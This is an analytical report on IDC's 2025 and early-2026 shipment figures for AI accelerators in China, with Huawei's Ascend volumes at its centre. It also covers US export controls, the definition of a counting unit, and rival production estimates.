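# Chinese AI chipmakers' 2025 shipments in the IDC figures of April 2026

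## AI accelerators, their makers in China and the trade limits around them

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built to train or run AI models in data centers. Chinese suppliers shipped about 1.65 million of them in China in 2025. The figure comes from the market research firm IDC, and Pan and Chen (2026), in *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market as Nvidia's lead shrinks*, reported it for Reuters on 1 April 2026, together with numbers for the largest suppliers:

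- Huawei: about 812,000
- T-Head, which belongs to Alibaba: about 265,000
- Kunlunxin, which belongs to Baidu: about 116,000
- Cambricon: about 116,000

Nvidia, the American company that leads the world market, shipped about 2.2 million AI accelerators in China in 2025, and its American rival AMD shipped about 160,000.

Once checked, IDC's shipment figures give a starting point for estimating how much computing power China gets from its own industry. They also bear on a policy dispute. In December 2025 the Trump administration decided to let Nvidia sell a stronger chip, the H200, to China. McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, writes in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that one motive was concern that Huawei was becoming a viable competitor, but thinks Huawei is falling further behind. Assessing either view requires knowing how many chips Huawei delivers and how powerful each one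 is, and the headline figure gives only the number of chips.

IDC is a commercial firm that counts shipments of phones, computers and other equipment by vendor and sells the data series, called trackers, to subscribers. It releases some totals for free, such as its figure of about 66 million for China's smartphone shipments in the second quarter of 2026 (IDC, 2026). The accelerator figures became public through reporters who had reviewed an IDC report, so most readers cannot look up the definitions behind them.

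Shipments are the units a supplier delivered during a period, so a chip finished in December 2025 and delivered in January 2026 counts toward 2025 production and 2026 shipments. Shipments can also differ from recorded sales, because a supplier may record the sale after delivery, and from chips in use, because it can take months for a delivered chip to be installed in a data center.

### From wafer to server

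Training runs very large amounts of data through a model and adjusts its internal numbers along the way, often using thousands of accelerators at once. Inference uses the finished model to answer requests. A single request needs far fewer chips than training, but serving millions of users takes a great many.

An accelerator begins as part of a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. A foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others, builds circuits on the wafer. The best-known foundries for AI chips are TSMC in Taiwan and SMIC in China. Building the circuits involves photolithography (printing patterns with light), etching and deposition, among other processes, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff in *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures for Front-End Fabricators*. The foundry repeats the same circuit across the wafer, and a saw cuts the wafer into pieces called dies.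 The die that does the arithmetic is called the logic die.

Larger dies are more likely to be defective. Epoch AI, a research organization, explains that because defects fall evenly across a wafer, the share of good dies drops exponentially as die area grows. In the simplest model, that share is e^(−D × A), where D is the number of defects per square centimeter and A is the die's area in square centimeters. At a hypothetical density of 0.2 defects per square centimeter, a die of 665 square millimeters has about a 26% chance of being good, and a die of 400 square millimeters about 45%. Those are roughly the sizes of the logic dies in Huawei's best chip of 2025 and its 2026 successor, respectively. Estimates of chip output based on wafer counts therefore depend heavily on an assumed defect density, which foundries seldom disclose.

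The next stage is packaging, which produces the finished chip. A package holds one or more logic dies and usually high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory dies. HBM stores data and feeds it to the logic die. The two need thousands of very fine connections, so the packaging company sets them side by side on an interposer, usually a thin piece of silicon with dense copper wiring. A foundry can make a single logic die only up to about 850 square millimeters, so designers join several in one package to get around that limit. Nvidia's Blackwell generation has two large logic dies and eight stacks of HBM, and Huawei's Ascend 910C also has two logic dies. One package normally counts as one unit, so a supplier with plenty of logic dies but too little HBM will finish few units.

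The package then goes onto a card, which is a board or module that plugs into a server. Pan and Chen use "card" and "chip" interchangeably for IDC's unit. More parts fail during production, and Nvidia's filing of May 2026 includes "final test yield fallout", the loss from products that fail the last test, among its production costs. An AI server commonly holds eight accelerators, and suppliers link servers into larger systems.

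The same delivery can produce very different counts depending on the unit. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which connects 384 Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks, counts as one system, 48 servers of eight chips each, 384 packages or 768 logic dies. Because each 910C package contains two logic dies, comparing a die estimate with a package count without converting gives an error of a factor of two.

Comparing package counts can mislead even when the counts are correct, because chips differ so much in computing power. Analysts therefore convert counts into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak arithmetic rate by that of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI rates Huawei's Ascend 950DT, a 2026 chip, at roughly half an H100. The measure is based on paper specifications and ignores memory and software, which both affect performance in practice.

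### The four suppliers

A domestic supplier is a company based in China that designs and brands the chip, wherever its parts were made. Huawei therefore counts as domestic even though some of its chips contain logic dies from Taiwan and memory from South Korea. IDC also separates graphics-type processors (GPUs), the kind Nvidia makes, from other designs, which it calls non-GPU accelerators. All four companies' chips are non-GPU accelerators.

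Huawei, based in Shenzhen, makes telecom equipment, phones and chips, including AI accelerators called Ascend. Epoch AI and McGuire both describe it as China's leading designer of AI chips. Huawei acknowledges that its chips are individually weaker than Nvidia's, and it tries to compensate by using more of them and by building large linked systems such as the CloudMatrix. The US government has put Huawei on its Entity List, which means exporters need a license to send it controlled goods.

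T-Head is the chip design unit of Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group. Alibaba Cloud belongs to the same group, so it is an in-house customer for T-Head. Its purchases may be harder to check than those of an outside customer, such as a telecom operator, because a chip that moves within a group may not appear as a separate sale in the published accounts.

Kunlunxin is the chip unit of Baidu, which runs China's best-known search engine. Baidu first developed the chips for its own search and AI services, so Kunlunxin too has a large in-house customer.

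Cambricon has no such parent. It designs accelerators, has foundries make them, and earns its money by selling to outside customers. Because its shares trade in Shanghai, it must publish regular accounts, which makes its shipment figure the easiest of the four to compare with reported revenue.

### The export controls that shaped 2025

US rules kept Nvidia's best products out of the market where all four companies sold their chips, and also restricted how the four could make those chips.

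On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export rules for the US Commerce Department, announced the first broad controls in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). Exporters now needed a license to send China advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, or to supply Chinese plants making logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometers or below. If a plant was Chinese-owned, the bureau would deny the license by default. The nanometer figure names a generation of manufacturing process, with smaller numbers meaning that more transistors fit in the same area. McGuire attributes SMIC's difficulty in getting past the 7-nanometer generation to equipment controls, so the limits on supplying plants probably shaped the Chinese chips of 2025 as much as the ban on Nvidia's chips did.

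The 2022 rule restricted only chips that exceeded limits on both arithmetic performance and the speed of links to other chips, so Nvidia made the A800 and H800 for China with slower links. On 17 October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the link-speed test in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023). It kept the performance limit and added one on "performance density", roughly the performance per unit of die area. Chips that exceeded either limit, including the A800 and H800, needed a license. Nvidia then designed the H20 to stay under both limits, giving up most of the arithmetic performance but keeping fast memory.

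The next two rules affected Chinese designers directly. On 2 December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security put controls on high-bandwidth memory, or HBM (*Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors*, 2024). The controls cover American HBM and much of the HBM made in other countries, because the United States claims jurisdiction over certain foreign products that depend on its technology. The same package added 140 organizations to the Entity List.

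Then came the foundries. TSMC had made chips that someone secretly diverted to Huawei, as BNN Bloomberg (2025) reported, and the Chinese company Sophgo allegedly had a part in it. On 15 January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security, in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence* (2025), added Sophgo to the Entity List and widened the license requirement for foundries and packaging companies that export certain advanced chips. They can avoid the requirement in three ways:

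- An approved or authorized designer attests that the chip falls below the performance limit.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other restricted destinations, and verifies its transistor count.
- An approved packaging company verifies the transistor count.

The rule made it much harder for a Chinese designer to order advanced AI chips abroad under a false description. It did not affect dies and memory already in China, which suppliers could still build into chips shipped in 2025.

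The H20 was by then the main Nvidia accelerator legally on sale in China, and US policy on it changed several times:

- On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to export the H20 to China. On 14 April it added that the requirement would last indefinitely, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. Nvidia (2025) reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion in that quarter before the block, another $2.5 billion that it could not ship, and a $4.5 billion charge for surplus stock and purchase commitments.
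- On 14 July 2025 Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licenses, as Fortune (2025) reported.
- In August 2025 the licenses began to arrive, but little trade followed. Nvidia's annual report puts H20 revenue under them at about $60 million. The Chinese government was by then discouraging purchases of the chip.
- On 8 December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would allow sales of the H200, which by McGuire's comparison has over six times the H20's processing power.
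- In February 2026 the government granted licenses for small amounts of H200s. Nvidia's filing three months later still showed no revenue from them.
- On 14 July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official responsible for export controls, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).
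- By 21 August 2026 the first deliveries had reached the internet companies ByteDance and Tencent, as James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported. Each company's US license reportedly covers up to 100,000 units, most of which must stay outside mainland China.

IDC's 2025 count includes no H200 sales under these licenses. The H20 block did take effect that year, which makes Nvidia's 2.2 million cards hard to explain. The $4.6 billion and the $60 million together come to about $2,100 per card, while Epoch AI prices Nvidia's B300, a current data center chip, at roughly $40,000. The H20 is much weaker, but surely not that cheap. Sales in the first weeks of January 2025, before Nvidia's fiscal year began, would explain a little of the gap. Distributors' existing stock and smuggled chips might explain more. The count may also include cheaper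 cards, since Nvidia could still ship workstation GPUs to China without a license. If it does, Nvidia's 55% share of units covers products of very different power, and the Chinese suppliers' 41% share is a poor guide to their share of computing power.

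## Rebuilding IDC's table and finding out what it counts

Pan and Chen's Reuters story is the public source for IDC's 2025 figures, but it gives neither the title nor the date of the IDC report. The story carries the line "Corrects to clarify attribution", so an earlier version must have credited the figures differently, though Reuters does not explain how. The line doesn't suggest that any number changed. A copy in the Emirati newspaper Khaleej Times, *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* (2026), has the same figures. It is safest to cite the figures as IDC data reported by Reuters, because readers can check the story but not the report.

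The story has no IDC figures for 2024, so it cannot show how fast any supplier grew.

### The table for 2025

Pan and Chen give unit counts for Nvidia, AMD and the four largest Chinese suppliers. For three smaller Chinese designers, Hygon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX, they give only percentages of total Chinese shipments. Multiplying those percentages by that total, 1.65 million, gives each designer's units, and subtraction gives the remainder for suppliers the story does not name.

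| Supplier | Units in 2025 | Share of Chinese suppliers' units | Share of all units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,200,000 | – | 55% |
| AMD | 160,000 | – | 4% |
| All Chinese suppliers | 1,650,000 | 100% | 41% |
| Huawei | 812,000 | 49% | 20% |
| T-Head | 265,000 | 16% | 7% |
| Kunlunxin | 116,000 | 7% | 3% |
| Cambricon | 116,000 | 7% | 3% |
| Hygon (derived) | 82,500 | 5% | 2% |
| MetaX (derived) | 66,000 | 4% | 2% |
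| Iluvatar CoreX (derived) | 49,500 | 3% | 1% |
| Unnamed Chinese suppliers (derived) | 143,000 | 9% | 4% |
| Total | 4,010,000 | – | 100% |

The derived rows are approximate because the reported percentages are rounded. A reported 5% could be anything from 4.5% to 5.5%, so Hygon's figure could be between about 74,000 and 91,000. The rounding errors add up in the last remainder, which could be between 110,000 and 175,000.

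IDC's figures for the first half of 2026 cover 11 Chinese suppliers. If IDC tracked the same 11 in 2025, four companies shared the 143,000 units, an average of about 36,000 each. Moore Threads, a GPU designer that appears in the 2026 figures, is probably one of them. Enflame and Biren are likely candidates too, because *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, lists both among Chinese accelerator makers.

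### What IDC counts as a unit

Pan and Chen use "card" and "chip" for the same unit, and they describe the 41% as a share of the "AI accelerator server market". Dividing 1.65 million by 4.01 million gives 41%, so the percentage is a share of accelerators, not of servers or spending.

No public IDC page that defines the unit in the China report has turned up. The nearest thing is the set of definitions that IDC attaches to its worldwide server figures, as in Seminara and Fernandez (2026), *Worldwide Server Market finished 2025 with an all-time record*. These definitions sort servers into three classes:

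- GPU servers have a built-in graphics processor, typically on a removable card. The definition sets no minimum performance and does not require that the processor be meant for AI.
- "Other accelerated" servers have a built-in ASIC or FPGA. An ASIC is a chip designed for one purpose, and an FPGA is a chip that the customer can reconfigure after manufacture.
- Non-accelerated servers have neither. IDC also puts a server here if its owner bought accelerators separately and installed them later.

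*Worldwide Server Market Revenue Hits Record $166.3 Billion in the Second Quarter* (Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez, September 2026) has a shorter version with the same classes.

If the China report follows these rules, it leaves out cards that buyers installed themselves and includes even weak graphics cards if a manufacturer built them into a server. It is less clear how the rules would apply to Alibaba, which both designs accelerators and runs the servers that hold them. IDC evidently counts at least some of its accelerators, since T-Head comes second among the Chinese suppliers.

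Prices suggest that the GPU class really is that broad. Stolarski and colleagues put the worldwide average price of a GPU server at about $118,600 in the second quarter of 2025 and $170,200 a year later. Eight Nvidia B300s alone would cost about $320,000 at Epoch AI's price. Many machines in the class must therefore hold fewer accelerators or much cheaper ones.

The definitions do not say whether a package with two logic dies counts once or twice, which matters most for Huawei's 812,000.

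### Ways to misread the table

Huawei accounted for 49% of Chinese suppliers' shipments and 20% of the whole market. The most likely mistake is to quote the 49% as its market share. The Reuters headline makes this mistake easier because it puts Chinese chipmakers' share of the market at "nearly half", when their combined share is 41%.

Other mistakes come from reading more into the numbers than IDC measured:

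- **Units as computing power.** At ChinaTalk's conversion rates, one Huawei Ascend 910C has the peak arithmetic of about five Nvidia H20s, yet each counts as one unit.
- **"Domestic" as made in China.** Pan and Chen write of "domestically branded shipments", which is a statement about whose name is on the chip. The investment bank Morgan Stanley estimates that China was 35% self-sufficient in AI chips in 2025 and will reach 45% in 2026, according to the Southern Metropolis Daily article *华为AI芯片中国市场出货量逼近英伟达* (2026), on the finance portal 东方财富网 (Eastmoney). Those percentages look as if they belong in a series with IDC's 41%, but the article does not say whether the bank measures units, value or place of manufacture.
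- **Shipments as production or sales.** Chips can sit in stock between each of these stages. Running totals cause a similar problem. ChinaTalk's 470,000 for T-Head covers every chip sold to date, while IDC's 265,000 covers one year.
- **Chips in China as the chips Chinese companies use.** These companies also rent computing power abroad. ChinaTalk's median estimate of what they can reach remotely is about 1.03 million H100-equivalents, more than its 904,000 for all the chips Chinese suppliers have delivered. The first estimate is very loose, with a 90% range of 600,000 to 1.8 million.

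Tom's Hardware, in *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*, describes the Chinese total as "1.65 million AI GPUs". Huawei, T-Head, Kunlunxin and Cambricon shipped 1.309 million of those units, so at least 79% are non-GPU accelerators. The article also compares Nvidia's 55% share with the 95% that the company claimed to have had before the export controls. Nvidia may have based the 95% on revenue or counted different products, so the 40-point drop may mix two measures.

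### What the first half of 2026 adds

In October 2026 Reuters reported a second set of IDC figures, for January to June of that year. In those figures, according to TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026), Nvidia shipped 678,000 accelerators in China, 44% fewer than a year earlier, and Huawei shipped 572,000. Nine of the 11 Chinese suppliers increased their shipments.

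Radar Digital's *Nvidia falls to 34% in China and Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) adds IDC's split by type. Shipments of non-GPU accelerators rose almost 80% to 1.016 million, while GPU shipments fell 26% to 991,000. The total was therefore about 2.007 million, and non-GPU accelerators outnumbered GPUs for the first time in these figures.

TechNode gives only rounded percentages for the smaller suppliers. Southern Metropolis Daily, whose reporter saw the IDC data, gives 133,000 units for T-Head and a range of 50,000 to 100,000 for each of the next four companies. Combining the two accounts narrows the ranges. For example, Cambricon's rounded 5% means at least 90,000 units, and the newspaper's range caps it at 100,000.

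| Supplier | Units, January–June 2026 | Share of all units |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 678,000 | 34% |
| Huawei | 572,000 | 28% |
| T-Head | 133,000 | 7% |
| Cambricon | 90,000–100,000 | 5% |
| Kunlunxin | 70,000–90,000 | 4% |
| Hygon | 50,000–70,000 | 3% |
| All others, including AMD and Moore Threads | about 390,000 | 19% |

None of these accounts gives a total for Chinese suppliers, but the table implies a range for their market share. The five Chinese companies listed, plus at least 50,000 units from Moore Threads, make up about 48% of the market. If AMD shipped nothing and all units except Nvidia's were Chinese, the share would be 66%. Both figures are higher than the 41% of 2025.

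IDC's GPU class includes Chinese chips as well as foreign ones. Subtracting Nvidia's 678,000 units leaves 313,000, which came from AMD and Chinese GPU designers.

The comparisons with a year earlier can also be used to split 2025 into halves, if IDC did not revise its 2025 figures in the meantime. Nvidia's 678,000 is 56% of its first-half 2025 shipments, which were therefore about 1.21 million. The same calculation for the two classes gives a first-half market of about 1.9 million. Radar Digital gave Huawei's first-half figure as "just over 300,000". Subtracting each first-half figure from the corresponding 2025 total gives the second-half figure.

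| | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | just over 300,000 | about 500,000 | 572,000 |
| Nvidia | about 1.21 million | about 990,000 | 678,000 |
| Whole market | about 1.9 million | about 2.1 million | 2.007 million |

Huawei's row depends on how literally one takes "just over". The Chinese accounts use a phrase that can mean anything from 300,000 to 400,000, and at the top of that range, shipments in the second half of 2025 would be only about 410,000. On the more natural reading, Huawei's shipments rose by about 90% in a year, but most of the increase came in the second half of 2025. Shipments in the first half of 2026 were only about 14% higher than in the previous half.

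T-Head's 133,000 is almost exactly half of its 265,000 for 2025. That may still be an increase on the first half of 2025, if it shipped more in the second half of that year, but it is much weaker than Cambricon's result of at least 90,000 units in six months, after 116,000 in all of 2025.

IDC also projects that shipments in 2026 will be 19% higher than in 2025, with GPU shipments down 9%, according to Radar Digital. That would mean about 4.8 million accelerators. China received roughly 2.6 million GPUs in 2025, so a 9% fall leaves about 2.4 million for 2026. To reach that, GPU shipments would have to recover to about 1.4 million in the second half. IDC may be counting on H200 deliveries, Chinese GPU designers, or both.

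### Why Nvidia's 2.2 million is hard to explain

Nvidia's H20 revenue looks too small for 2.2 million cards, and estimated unit sales also look too low. ChinaTalk, using Epoch AI's data, estimates that Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s between the chip's launch and the block of April 2025. Some of those shipped in 2024. Even if all of them counted toward 2025, IDC's figure would still include about 700,000 other Nvidia units.

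The half-year split makes the puzzle harder because it puts about 990,000 Nvidia accelerators in the second half of 2025, after the block, and another 678,000 in the first half of 2026. That is nearly 1.7 million in twelve months. Nvidia sold so little under its H20 and H200 licenses that very few of these units can have been new, licensed H20s or H200s.

Old stock could explain part of it. If IDC counts an accelerator when the server containing it ships, an H20 that Nvidia sold in March 2025 might appear in the figures for that autumn. But old stock cannot raise the number of H20s above 1.5 million.

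Smuggling could explain another part. ChinaTalk's simulation gives a median of 312,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China in 2025, with a 90% range of 176,000 to 565,000. The number of physical chips was probably smaller, because Nvidia's B200, the model smugglers offered most, counts as about 2.5 H100s. If all the smuggled chips were B200s, the median would be about 125,000 chips. It is also unclear whether IDC's figures would include them. The news portal 凤凰网 (Phoenix), in *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), reports that IDC did not specify which products made up Nvidia's share in 2026, or whether they included the B200 and B300.

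Stock and smuggling still don't add up to IDC's estimate. All 1.5 million H20s plus 565,000 smuggled chips, the top of ChinaTalk's range, come to less than 2.1 million, and both assumptions are generous. So either IDC's estimate is too high or it includes many other Nvidia cards. The second seems more likely because IDC's server definitions include any graphics card that a manufacturer builds into a server, and Nvidia could still sell some weaker cards to China without a license.

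IDC's figure for AMD has a similar problem on a smaller scale. ChinaTalk, again using Epoch AI's data, puts Chinese purchases of the MI308X, AMD's counterpart to the H20, at 32,500 to date. IDC says AMD shipped 160,000 cards in 2025 alone. AMD also makes FPGAs, which IDC counts as accelerators in its server definitions, so the rest of the 160,000 may not be AI chips in the usual sense.

Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, said in September 2026 that Nvidia's share in China is hard to count, but that Ascend had probably overtaken Nvidia, based on the data Huawei could gather, 东方财富网 reports. Huawei has an interest in that conclusion, and IDC still put Nvidia 106,000 units ahead in the first half of the year. Both could be right if IDC included more than 106,000 cheap or smuggled cards that Huawei left out.

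This affects market shares because Nvidia's units are more than half of the denominator. If N is the number of Nvidia units, Huawei's 2025 market share is 812,000 / (N + 160,000 + 1,650,000). The table uses two lower values of N, first the most H20s that could have shipped and then a round number for illustration.

| Nvidia's units in 2025 | Nvidia's market share | Chinese suppliers' market share | Huawei's market share | Huawei's share of Chinese units |
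|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 million (IDC) | 55% | 41% | 20% | 49% |
| 1.5 million | 45% | 50% | 25% | 49% |
| 1.0 million | 36% | 59% | 29% | 49% |

A narrower definition of an AI accelerator could thus put Chinese suppliers ahead of Nvidia in 2025 even if their shipments stayed the same. Replacing AMD's 160,000 with 32,500 has a much smaller effect, raising the Chinese share from 41% to about 42%. The last column does not change because it does not depend on Nvidia's or AMD's units. It would change only if IDC had miscounted the Chinese suppliers' units, or if a narrower definition also excluded some of their cards.

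## Huawei's 812,000: which Ascend chips they were and whether the number holds

The Reuters story does not break Huawei's 812,000 units down by product. Epoch AI identifies the Ascend 910B and 910C as Huawei's main models of recent years, and most estimates of the company's 2025 volume count only those two. A 910C holds two logic dies and a 910B holds one, so the total computing power of the 812,000 units depends heavily on the mix of the two models.

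### The 910B and the 910C

CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, studied Huawei's technical documents and found at least four versions of the 910B, which first appeared in those documents in October 2022. The versions differ in clock speed and in how many processing cores are active. CSET calculates peak speed by multiplying the number of active cores by the clock speed and by 8,704, the number of operations each core performs per clock cycle. By this calculation, the 910B3, with 20 active cores at 1.8 gigahertz, peaks at about 313 trillion operations per second, or 313 TFLOPS.

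That speed applies to 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. Many chips are about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but often good enough for inference.

| | Ascend 910B | Ascend 910C |
|---|---|---|
| Logic dies per package | 1 | 2 |
| Memory | 64 GB (910B4: 32 GB) | 128 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,600 GB/s (910B4: 800 GB/s) | 3,200 GB/s |
| Peak 16-bit speed | 280–400 TFLOPS | 780–800 TFLOPS |
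| Peak 8-bit speed | 560–800 TOPS | about 1,500–1,600 TOPS (assumed) |

TFLOPS and TOPS both measure trillions of operations per second, TFLOPS for floating-point numbers and TOPS for whole numbers. The most commonly quoted 16-bit speeds are 320 TFLOPS for the 910B and 800 for the 910C, though Epoch AI suspects that the 800 is rounded. Huawei's rotating chairman Eric Xu (Xu Zhijun) supports that suspicion in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (2025), where he credits a system of 384 910Cs with up to 300,000 TFLOPS, or about 781 per chip.

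The 8-bit speed of the 910C is less certain. Epoch AI found no published figure and assumed twice the 16-bit speed, which is the ratio for the 910B. This is reasonable because the same dies can go into either chip. However, the estimate is for INT8, a format for whole numbers. Xu said the next generation would add support for FP8, an 8-bit format that can represent fractions. Comparing a 910C with a chip rated in FP8 therefore mixes two formats.

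*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that a single 910C die ran 8-bit matrix multiplication, the main operation in AI models, at 77% to 83% of its peak speed. The tests used at most 327 GB/s of memory bandwidth, about a fifth of what one die has, so memory did not limit its speed. Work that reads more data for each calculation would probably fall further below the peak.

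Some older documents mention a "910 B" from Huawei's first generation, in 2019, which is a different chip from the later 910B. CSET writes that Huawei cut the 910C back to the level of the 910B, citing later documents that listed 24 cores instead of 50. Xu's figure of about 781 TFLOPS per chip rules that out for the 910C that Huawei deployed. The 24 cores may have been the count for just one of the chip's two dies. By CSET's formula, two 24-core dies at 1.8 gigahertz would reach 752 TFLOPS, close to the published speeds.

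### The systems, and the chips that came too late

In March 2025, Huawei launched the Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD, which links up to 384 Ascend 910C chips. Xu says CloudMatrix384 is a cloud service built on these machines, though many writers, including Epoch AI, use the name for the hardware. The 910B mostly went into conventional servers. CSET used documents for more than 20 server products with chips from the first two Ascend generations.

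The Ascend 950PR and the Atlas 350 card are 2026 products. The 950PR entered mass production only in March 2026, according to Reuters' *Huawei expects AI chip revenue to jump at least 60% this year* (2026). A hurried reader of Tom's Hardware could mistake the 812,000 for chips of this class, because it reports the figure beside the news that Huawei had launched the Atlas 350 "last week" and compares the card's performance with the Nvidia H20's.

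Using the newer 950PR's specifications for 2025 would make Huawei look worse in some respects. Xu says the 950PR delivers 1,000 TFLOPS at 8 bits, which is less than the speed assumed for the 910C, and Epoch AI says it has half the 910C's memory bandwidth.

### The rival estimates

Estimates of Huawei's 2025 volume range from 200,000 to more than 800,000, and most date from before the year was over.

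The early figures came from plans and bank forecasts. *Despite Huawei's progress, Nvidia continues to dominate AI chips market in China*, from MERICS, a German institute that studies China, describes a plan for 300,000 910Bs and 100,000 910Cs. In April, TrendForce (2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei would deliver more than 800,000 of the two chips combined. The bank Mizuho then forecast more than 700,000, but that total includes an older chip, the 910A, according to the passage of its note that Wccftech quotes.

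Two more detailed accounts followed in September. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, written for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) expected 805,000 units, of which 653,000 would be 910Cs. Bloomberg's sources put the number of 910Cs much lower, at about 300,000, in an article that Gulf News also published as *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*.

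Epoch AI compares several of these numbers and adds two others, from the investment firm Bernstein and the US Commerce Department.

| Source | Date and type | What it counts | 910B | 910C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MERICS | early 2025, plan | output | 300,000 | 100,000 | 400,000 |
| Wall Street Journal, via TrendForce | April 2025, forecast | deliveries | – | – | over 800,000 |
| Mizuho, via TechNode | May 2025, forecast | shipments, including the 910A | – | – | over 700,000 |
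| US Commerce Department, via Epoch AI | by September 2025, forecast | Ascend chips, scope unclear | – | – | 200,000 |
| SemiAnalysis (Patel and colleagues) | September 2025, forecast | shipments | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 |
| Bloomberg, via Gulf News | September 2025, forecast | 910C only | – | about 300,000 | – |
| Bernstein, via Epoch AI | undated | production | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 |
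| Epoch AI | synthesis of other estimates | production | about 200,000 | about 600,000 | about 800,000 |
| IDC | reported April 2026 | shipments in China | – | – | 812,000 |

The Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 is about a quarter of IDC's. Epoch AI suggests that it may cover only chips made entirely within China, which would exclude many Ascends because Huawei was still using logic dies from TSMC and imported memory. But China produced so little high-bandwidth memory in 2025 that hardly any Ascend could have been made entirely there. The explanation is more plausible if the department considered only where the logic dies were made. Even then, Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies for far more than 200,000 chips, and they call the figure "significantly off the mark".

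The number 200,000 also turns up elsewhere with other meanings, which makes it easy to quote wrongly:

- Epoch AI uses it for 910Bs produced in 2025.
- MERICS uses it for 910Bs sold in 2024.
- Bloomberg's sources used it for the 910Cs that Huawei was ready to sell to customers in 2025, on top of about 100,000 for its own cloud unit and possibly some state-linked projects.

Estimates of Huawei's 2024 shipments vary just as much, so they make a poor baseline for growth. IDC's 812,000 would be a 60% increase over Patel and colleagues' estimate of 507,000, but about four times MERICS's estimate of 200,000.

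### Counting dies and counting packages

Each 910B adds one die and each 910C adds two, so the number of dies equals the number of units plus the number of 910Cs. If 203,000 of the 812,000 units were 910Bs and 609,000 were 910Cs, which is Epoch AI's ratio, they held 203,000 + 2 × 609,000 = 1,421,000 dies. Other sources' splits give different totals:

| Split applied to 812,000 units | 910B | 910C | Logic dies |
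|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis's ratio | 153,000 | 659,000 | 1.47 million |
| Epoch AI's ratio | 203,000 | 609,000 | 1.42 million |
| Bernstein's ratio | 406,000 | 406,000 | 1.22 million |
| Bloomberg's 300,000 910Cs, the rest 910B | 512,000 | 300,000 | 1.11 million |

Bloomberg's report on Huawei's plan for 2026 shows how dies and finished chips get mixed up. Huawei intended to make 700,000 finished chips, 600,000 of them 910Cs with two dies each and 100,000 of a new design with four. The 910Cs would need 1.2 million dies and the new chips 400,000, for the article's total of "1.6 million dies".

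Counted in packages, Huawei's plan was about 14% below IDC's 2025 figure of 812,000. The 1.6 million in the plan are dies, so comparing them directly with IDC's figure makes it look as if Huawei planned to double its shipments. Dividing all the dies by two gives 800,000 packages, which is too high because it counts each four-die chip as two chips.

The planned growth in dies depends on which 2025 total is used. Bloomberg's sources put Huawei's 2025 total at up to 1 million dies, which would make the growth 60%. IDC's total and Epoch AI's ratio imply 1.42 million dies, and growth from that base would be only 13%. The sources' totals for both years also include dies that Huawei already had in stock, so they do not measure what foundries made in each year.

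Bloomberg's numbers also imply that Huawei could have finished no more than about 700,000 chips, about 112,000 fewer than IDC counts. At two dies each, about 300,000 910Cs would use 600,000 of the 1 million dies, leaving at most 400,000 for single-die 910Bs.

IDC might conceivably have counted dies. The 812,000 would then fit under Bloomberg's limit of 1 million, and the number of finished chips would be much lower, at about 464,000 using Epoch AI's ratio or 512,000 if 300,000 of them were 910Cs. The wording of the Reuters story leaves some room for this, since Khaleej Times' copy has Huawei shipping "AI chips" while Nvidia, AMD and T-Head ship "cards". But IDC more likely counted packages, because a firm that tracks servers has little reason to count the dies inside a package, and its market total would otherwise add Huawei's dies to everyone else's cards.

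### How much the agreement proves

IDC's 812,000 is within 1% of SemiAnalysis's 805,000, and Epoch AI's 800,000 is close to both. These figures do not amount to three separate confirmations.

Epoch AI combined other analysts' estimates of Huawei's chips rather than making its own count. For the 910C, it chose a number near SemiAnalysis's because it found that work more detailed and considered the firm more expert in semiconductors. Epoch's 800,000 therefore adds almost no independent support for IDC's figure beyond SemiAnalysis's 805,000.

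The IDC and SemiAnalysis estimates may be independent, but there is no public way to check. Patel and colleagues published the SemiAnalysis number with almost four months of 2025 left, so part of it was a forecast. The forecast may simply have been good, but IDC may also have consulted published estimates, or both firms may have relied on the same people in the supply chain. A figure of about 800,000 had been in the press since the Wall Street Journal's report in April 2025.

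IDC counts only shipments within China, while SemiAnalysis sets no such limit. The difference probably matters little because, according to Huxiu's *华为发布Peerium计算架构与灵衢总线，昇腾芯片中国市场占有率超英伟达* (2026), Huawei gives priority to customers in China and supplies only small quantities abroad. In the same article, Xu says Huawei delivers as many Ascends as it can make. If that was also true in 2025, production estimates such as Epoch AI's should be close to shipments.

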